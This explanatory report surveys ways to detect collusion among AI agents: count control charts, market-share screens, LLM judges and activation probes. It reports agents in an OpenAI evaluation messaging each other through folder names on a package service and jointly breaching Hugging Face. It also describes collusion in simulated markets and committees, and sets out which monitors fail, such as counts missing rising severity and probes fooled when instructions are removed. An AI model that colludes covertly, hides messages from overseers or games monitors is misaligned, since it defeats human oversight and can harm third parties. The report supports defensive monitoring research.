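A useful compromise may be to give priority to agents with the hardest tasks. The evaluation behind the attack had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the operator charted messages from agents with those tasks separately, most of the relevant messages would be in a much smaller total. The operator could have chosen this grouping before the incident, because records of earlier evaluations show which tasks no model has solved.

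OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package service. An alarm on the first write would still have worked, since it doesn't need to identify the sender, but the responders would have needed other records to find out which agent wrote the note.

### Rising severity at a flat rate

The strongest evidence against relying on counts comes from OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The researchers searched the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, for signs of unauthorized communication between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant over the part of training they plotted, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

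An invented example shows why a chart would miss this. Suppose agents make 100 unauthorized contacts a day, one of which is serious. Later they make 10 serious contacts and 90 trivial ones a day. The number of serious contacts has increased tenfold, but the total is still 100, so no control chart of the total can detect the change. A chart of serious contacts would detect it immediately, but to make one, the operator has to know what the agents wrote or were thinking.

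OpenAI's graphs show how often its review found unauthorized communication, not how many messages the agents sent, and they cover one training run. The model was also changing throughout that run, whereas a chart of deployed agents would usually follow the same model for weeks. The finding still undermines the assumption that coordination becomes more frequent as it becomes more dangerous. The finding is less of a problem for a rule that flags every unauthorized message, which would have raised alarms throughout the run.

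Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon about 60% of the messages and files on the message board were related to it. The message rate peaked that day, but OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which would probably have increased traffic even if the agents had kept to their earlier projects. Dividing the message count by the number of running agents would have removed some of that effect, but it still could not have shown that the agents had changed their target.

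### Earlier alarms and the people who receive them

OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and actions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time of the breach, OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident.

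In theory, an alarm on the first write would have come earlier, about 60 hours before the breach, although "more than a day" could also mean two days. The monitor's advantage is that its alert can describe what an agent is planning. A responder would have learned very little from an alarm about a new folder with a strange name, and might reasonably have dismissed it.

Both estimates benefit from hindsight. OpenAI says it improved its retrospective reviews using what it had learned about this incident, and its report gives no false alarm rate for the deployed monitor. Wijk and colleagues did not check the report's claims, as doing so was outside the scope of their investigation. The estimate for the first write assumes that the operator had already chosen to watch for new folders on a package server, before anyone knew that agents would use folder names as messages.

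The message timestamps are also approximate. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them and warn that they may contain small errors. They place the first message on the evening of 8 July, while OpenAI's timeline has it at 16:01 UTC. An error of a few hours would make little difference to a lead of two and a half days, but it could change the order of events in an hourly chart. The wiki's records are more precise. Lütje compared 13,403 edits with a separate server log and found that 99.7% matched a write request to the second.

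An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June the responders already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the evaluation continued. After the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the board existed or why the communication mattered. An EWMA alarm in mid-June would have given the responders less information than they had on 27 June, so there is little reason to think it alone would have stopped the run.

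OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. Under its new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An operator could apply the same rule to the first write on a forbidden channel, since the responder has only one message to read. The rule would be harder to apply to an EWMA alarm on a busy channel, where the evidence may be a few extra messages an hour over a whole day. A responder could rarely rule out collusion in half an hour, so most of the chart's roughly two false alarms a month would stop legitimate work.

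## Coordination that counts miss, and the detectors that can see it

Two companies that sell the same two products can reduce competition by each specializing in a different one. They may not need to discuss this, because each can use the other's past sales to predict what it will do next. AI agents that run companies could do the same. Such tacit collusion leaves no messages to count, so an operator has to measure something else to detect it.

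### Output and prices

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in a simulated market. In each round, both agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they could see up to 30 past rounds of prices, output, market shares and profits. Nobody told them to collude, but half of the 90 runs without safeguards ended in what the researchers class as severe collusion.

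This classification compares the agents' output with an equilibrium in which neither company could earn more by changing only its own output. Some specialisation is normal in equilibrium if each company can make one of the products more cheaply. The study builds on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a unit cost either 40 or 50 to make. With their demand formula, a company in equilibrium would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 and 5. Each company would then have 94% of the market for its cheaper product instead of 64%, which would be obvious on a chart of market shares.

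An alarm on that chart would not prove that customers had lost money. In this example, total output of each product rises from 73 to 85 units, so its price falls from 63.3 to 57.5. Companies that colluded to maximise their joint profit would make only 60 units of each and charge 70. An operator should therefore chart prices as well as market shares.

In another 90 runs, a program checked the output figures for signs of collusion, such as one company dominating a product or both companies changing their output in the same direction at once. When these measures crossed fixed thresholds, the program issued warnings, then fines, and occasionally suspended a company. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. An unenforced ban in the agents' instructions reduced it only to 44.4%.

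The program based its fines partly on the same measures the researchers used to classify collusion. The agents may therefore have learned to stay below the thresholds without becoming fully competitive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, but the experiment had no companies known to be competing honestly, so it cannot show how many of these actions were false alarms.

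Unlike the limits on an ordinary control chart, the thresholds came mainly from economic theory instead of recent history, so collusion that begins on the first day does not become part of the baseline. To use this approach in a real market, an operator would have to estimate costs and demand. Monitoring would still be necessary with models from different companies, because mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

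Idowu and colleagues describe similar checks, called screens, that competition authorities and other regulators run on human-run companies. In wholesale electricity markets, regulators look for prices that bunch together, generators that hold back capacity at the same time, and sudden breaks in the pattern of bids. A screen for sudden breaks does much the same job as a control chart. In public procurement, authorities receive too many tenders to check by hand, so they use programs trained on past cartel cases. These programs measure how widely bids are spread and check whether companies take turns winning.

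If four equally matched companies compete for 12 contracts and each contest is independent, the probability that they win in strict rotation is about one in 700,000. But rotation can also happen innocently, for example when a company that has just won a contract is too busy to bid for the next one. Agents that run on the same model may likewise change their prices together because they react to the same news in the same way.

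### Comparing words with actions

Agents may also keep sending the same number of messages while the content changes. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *COLOSSEUM* with teams that had to agree on a plan, such as who would take which software task. In some runs, two of the agents also had a private channel.

The researchers measured collusion in two ways. A language model read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. To assess actions, they calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned with a different choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They then subtracted the pair's average regret from the other agents' average regret. If the pair's average regret were one point and the others' were four, the pair's advantage would be three points.

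Across 19 models, adding the private channel without suggesting collusion raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real increase. Models with a larger increase in the judge's score did not reliably gain more advantage. Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but often don't act on the plan.

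The higher scores may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private message from these runs, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests others for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more opportunity to communicate.

The results were clearer when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. In 15 of the 19 models the pair gained an advantage, and in 15 the judge's score rose by at least one point. The agents talked in fixed rounds, so the message count would probably have been similar without this instruction. A judge would also help detect a change like the one OpenAI found in training, where serious communication rose while the overall rate stayed flat.

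Charting the team's total performance would not be enough. In a simulated hospital, some colluding pairs included the agent that controlled shared supplies. When these pairs tried to benefit themselves without harming the team, total regret stayed near its level in honest runs, but the pair usually did better than the other agents. An operator would have to compare groups of agents to notice this, and Nakamura and colleagues assumed the pair was already known. Searching all possible pairs would bring back the problem of false alarms across many charts. Calculating regret also requires a known reward for every choice, which most real work does not have.

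### Looking inside the models

A judge can miss collusion if agents hide meaning in ordinary text, so researchers have turned to probes. These look for patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, by Rose and colleagues, introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for testing such probes. Its main part has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. Each scenario has an honest version and a version in which some members secretly push for the worse option. The researchers trained probes on these discussions, then tested them on unfamiliar tasks, including 72 runs of jobs such as code review and news writing and 40 runs of a card game in which two players could share hidden signals.

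The measure of performance was the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the card game, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Judges that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples of the kind of signal involved. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games.

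The card game results probably overstate what an operator could expect, because no method was best on every task and an operator would have to choose one before knowing which would work. The test also had only 20 honest games, so even a detector that raised no false alarms in them could have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 14%.

Performance was lower on the other unfamiliar jobs. Mohsin and Rahman reanalysed the released data and found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 for the best method on each model. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, these methods caught only 17% to 23% of collusion. These figures are uncertain because there were at most 36 honest runs.

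Probes also need labelled examples of collusion, which may not exist for a tactic that nobody expected. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, which needs no labels. It translates each agent's activations into words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it writes them. It then looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group, and averages this difference over several turns. The pair with the highest average is the suspect. The table compares J-PACT's average AUROC over four models with that of NARCBench's labelled probes.

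| Test | Labelled probe | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Other jobs | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Card game with hidden signals | 0.999 | 0.991 |

J-PACT works best when all the agents run on the same model and have the same role. It did little better than guessing on the other jobs, where a developer might work with three reviewers. Even honest reviewers share concepts because of their role. Molinari and Bettineschi also had only one observation per agent on these jobs, compared with three on the committees and seven in the card game. J-PACT can split four agents into two pairs but cannot tell which pair is colluding.

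The translated words do seem connected to how the models handle hidden signals. When Molinari and Bettineschi swapped two concepts inside the receiving agent, it misread one kind of signal as its opposite in 57% of cases, compared with 2% before the swap. Swapping random concepts had almost no effect. But an operator who accesses a closed model through its developer's interface cannot use J-PACT or a probe.

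### How tests can flatter a detector

Some of the high scores reflect how researchers set up their tests. Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls and show how much each can inflate a detector's reported performance.

If colluders succeed by voting for a certain option, a detector that scores the discussion after its outcome is known can simply look for those votes. NARCBench scores its committee discussions after the vote. An operator who wants to prevent a bad decision needs the alarm before the vote, when this evidence does not exist.

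A probe can also score well by detecting the instruction to collude, which only the colluders receive in most tests. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

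Mohsin and Rahman's best probe separated the two groups perfectly until they removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed. They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and could join or refuse, and it kept more of its accuracy when they removed the instruction. The table shows how the outcome and the instruction affect several detectors.

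| Detector | AUROC with the clue | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option | 0.990 after the vote | Detects nothing before the vote |
| Language models as judges | 0.97 after the vote | 0.67 before the vote |
| Best probe, colluders against refusers | 1.00 with the instruction | 0.61 without it |
| Probe trained on free choices, colluders against refusers | 0.93 with the instruction | 0.73 without it |

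The probe trained on free choices is still a weak alarm. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts with 1% false alarms, and more training examples did not help. J-PACT may have the same problem as the other probes, because Molinari and Bettineschi compared colluders with agents that had honest instructions. The concepts a colluding pair shared could therefore come from the instruction they shared.

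Detecting an instruction can still be useful if an attacker has slipped it into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model so that it needed no instruction. Their best probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at the threshold set on the earlier discussions, it raised false alarms in at least a fifth of the honest runs. The operator would therefore need a new threshold for each setting.

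The remaining pitfall is that a probe may look far better than a detector that reads text only because the public discussion contains little evidence. Mohsin and Rahman suggest first measuring how much a very good reader of the discussion could detect. They could detect 5% of attempts from the agents' public positions, but that is not a true upper limit, because their ordinary text detectors caught between 10% and 25%, perhaps by using tone or phrasing. Their best probe caught 86%, far more than either figure, but much of the gap comes from the probe's access to the instruction.

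These tests may also be a poor guide to agents that start colluding without being told to. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on released conversations of this kind, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. But in another set of conversations used by Rose and colleagues, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 cases. An operator therefore cannot assume that either text or activations will be enough.

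### When honest agents talk more

Message counts can also raise false alarms when honest teamwork produces more messages. A chart of private messages would flag the honest coordinators in Mohsin and Rahman's committees as readily as the colluders. Looking inside the models does not necessarily solve this, since the reconstructed AcMAS detector flagged 76% of the honest coordinators.

Mohsin and Rahman also tried a classifier that used only the length and number of an agent's messages, its speaking position and the size of the committee. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but scored only 0.542 against refusers. Each agent sent one public message per round, so the classifier probably relied on message length rather than count. An operator could chart average message length with little extra work, but should first check whether honest agents with unusual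 tasks also trigger the alarm.

Treating every busy team as suspicious could do harm. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly aggressive sanctions can make agents too cautious to cooperate when it would be useful. An alarm from a count chart should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone restricts or penalises the agents.

### Using counts to decide what to read

According to Idowu and colleagues, competition authorities screen constantly for red flags, and investigators then examine the flagged cases in more depth. An operator could similarly use count charts to choose which conversations a judge reads.

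This example uses assumed numbers. An operator has 50 channels, each averaging 20 messages an hour. Having a judge read every message costs one cent per message, or $7,200 for a 30-day month. The judge catches 80% of the colluding groups whose messages it reads, and wrongly reports 1% of honest channel-days (one day of messages on one channel). If the judge misses a group's collusion the first time, reading that group's messages again does not help.

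Each channel also has an EWMA chart that gives one false alarm per 370 hours, or about 97 a month across all channels. After an alarm, the judge reads that channel's previous 24 hours of messages. Half of the colluding groups send enough extra messages to trigger an alarm on the first day, and the other half do not change their message count. The table compares this plan with reading everything and with choosing channel-days at random.

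| Plan | Channel-days read per month | Cost of reading | False reports per month | One-day collusion caught | Ten-day collusion caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,500 | $7,200 | 15 | 80% | 80% |
| Read after count alarms | 97 | $467 | 1 | 43% | 60% |
| Read a random 6.5% | 97 | $467 | 1 | 5% | 39% |
| Read after count alarms, plus a random 5% | 172 | $827 | 1.7 | 44% | 68% |

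Using the charts, the judge catches about half as many one-day cases as it would by reading everything, at about 6% of the cost. This is much better than spending the same money on random checks, especially when collusion is brief. The charts' false alarms also lead the judge to some groups whose counts have not changed, but only by chance. Extra random checks are worthwhile if the operator is worried about quiet collusion that lasts for days.

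The saving depends on keeping false alarms rare. If the counts had four times the Poisson variance and the operator did not widen the limits, each chart would give a false alarm about every 20 hours, and the judge would then read most of the traffic.

A judge can also make the final reports much more trustworthy. In the earlier example, where 1% of weeks involved collusion, only 2.2% of weeks with a count alarm did. If this judge then read the messages and its errors were independent of the chart's, about 64% of the weeks it reported would involve collusion. But a busy honest team might cause false alarms from both the chart and the judge. If the judge wrongly reported 10% of honest teams after an alarm instead of 1%, the share would fall to about 15%. The operator should test the judge on busy honest channels as well as typical ones.

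### Charting something other than messages

An operator who can afford to have a judge read everything could plot the judge's scores on a control chart. Suppose the average score for a channel varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one point. An increase of 0.51 points, like the one Nakamura and colleagues found, would be about half a standard deviation. By Lucas and Saccucci's figures, an EWMA chart would take about 33 days to detect that increase and about ten days to detect an increase of one point. If the judge can identify individual messages about serious wrongdoing, raising an alarm immediately is better than waiting for an average to rise.

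Changing the judge would require a new baseline. Nakamura and colleagues found that a smaller model gave lower collusion scores to the same kind of runs. Scores on a scale from 0 to 5 may also be zero most of the time, so the operator should set the control limits from records of ordinary traffic instead of assuming a normal distribution.

Researchers have tested some combinations of a measurement and an alarm, but mostly in simulations.

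| Measurement | How it raises an alarm | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares and output | Fixed thresholds over recent rounds | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues combined it with fines in simulated markets |
| Probe scores | A threshold after each round of discussion | Mohsin and Rahman tested it in simulated committees |
| Agents' answers to fixed questions | A Shewhart-type chart | Helm and colleagues tested it in simulated groups |
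| Judge scores and regret | No running alarm | Nakamura and colleagues compared them across completed runs |
| Message counts, followed by a judge | A count chart triggers the inspection | None of these studies tested it |

Mohsin and Rahman's live alarm used the highest score among the agents in the latest round and did not use earlier rounds. This worked well because the score jumped as soon as an agent received the instruction to collude. An EWMA or CUSUM chart would be more useful if the score rose gradually. They also tested a search that identifies a suspected group of any size, which would help an operator decide whose messages to read after an alarm.

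Rose and colleagues propose a way to turn any detector's score into a running test. The operator converts each score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if nobody is colluding. The operator then uses a formula to convert each p-value into the return on a bet, and multiplies the returns together. If the p-values are valid and the operator raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

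With their formula, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by about 4.5, so four in a row would trigger an alarm. A p-value of 0.5, which is typical when nobody is colluding, multiplies it by 0.64. Ten of these would reduce the total to 0.011, and it would then take seven results of 0.01 to trigger the alarm instead of four. Monitoring also ends, with a finding of no evidence of collusion, if the total falls below a lower limit. If that limit were 0.05, seven results of 0.5 would be enough to end it. This may be suitable for a short discussion, but an operator who watches agents for months would do better with a CUSUM chart or an e-detector, which can continue testing for collusion that begins later.
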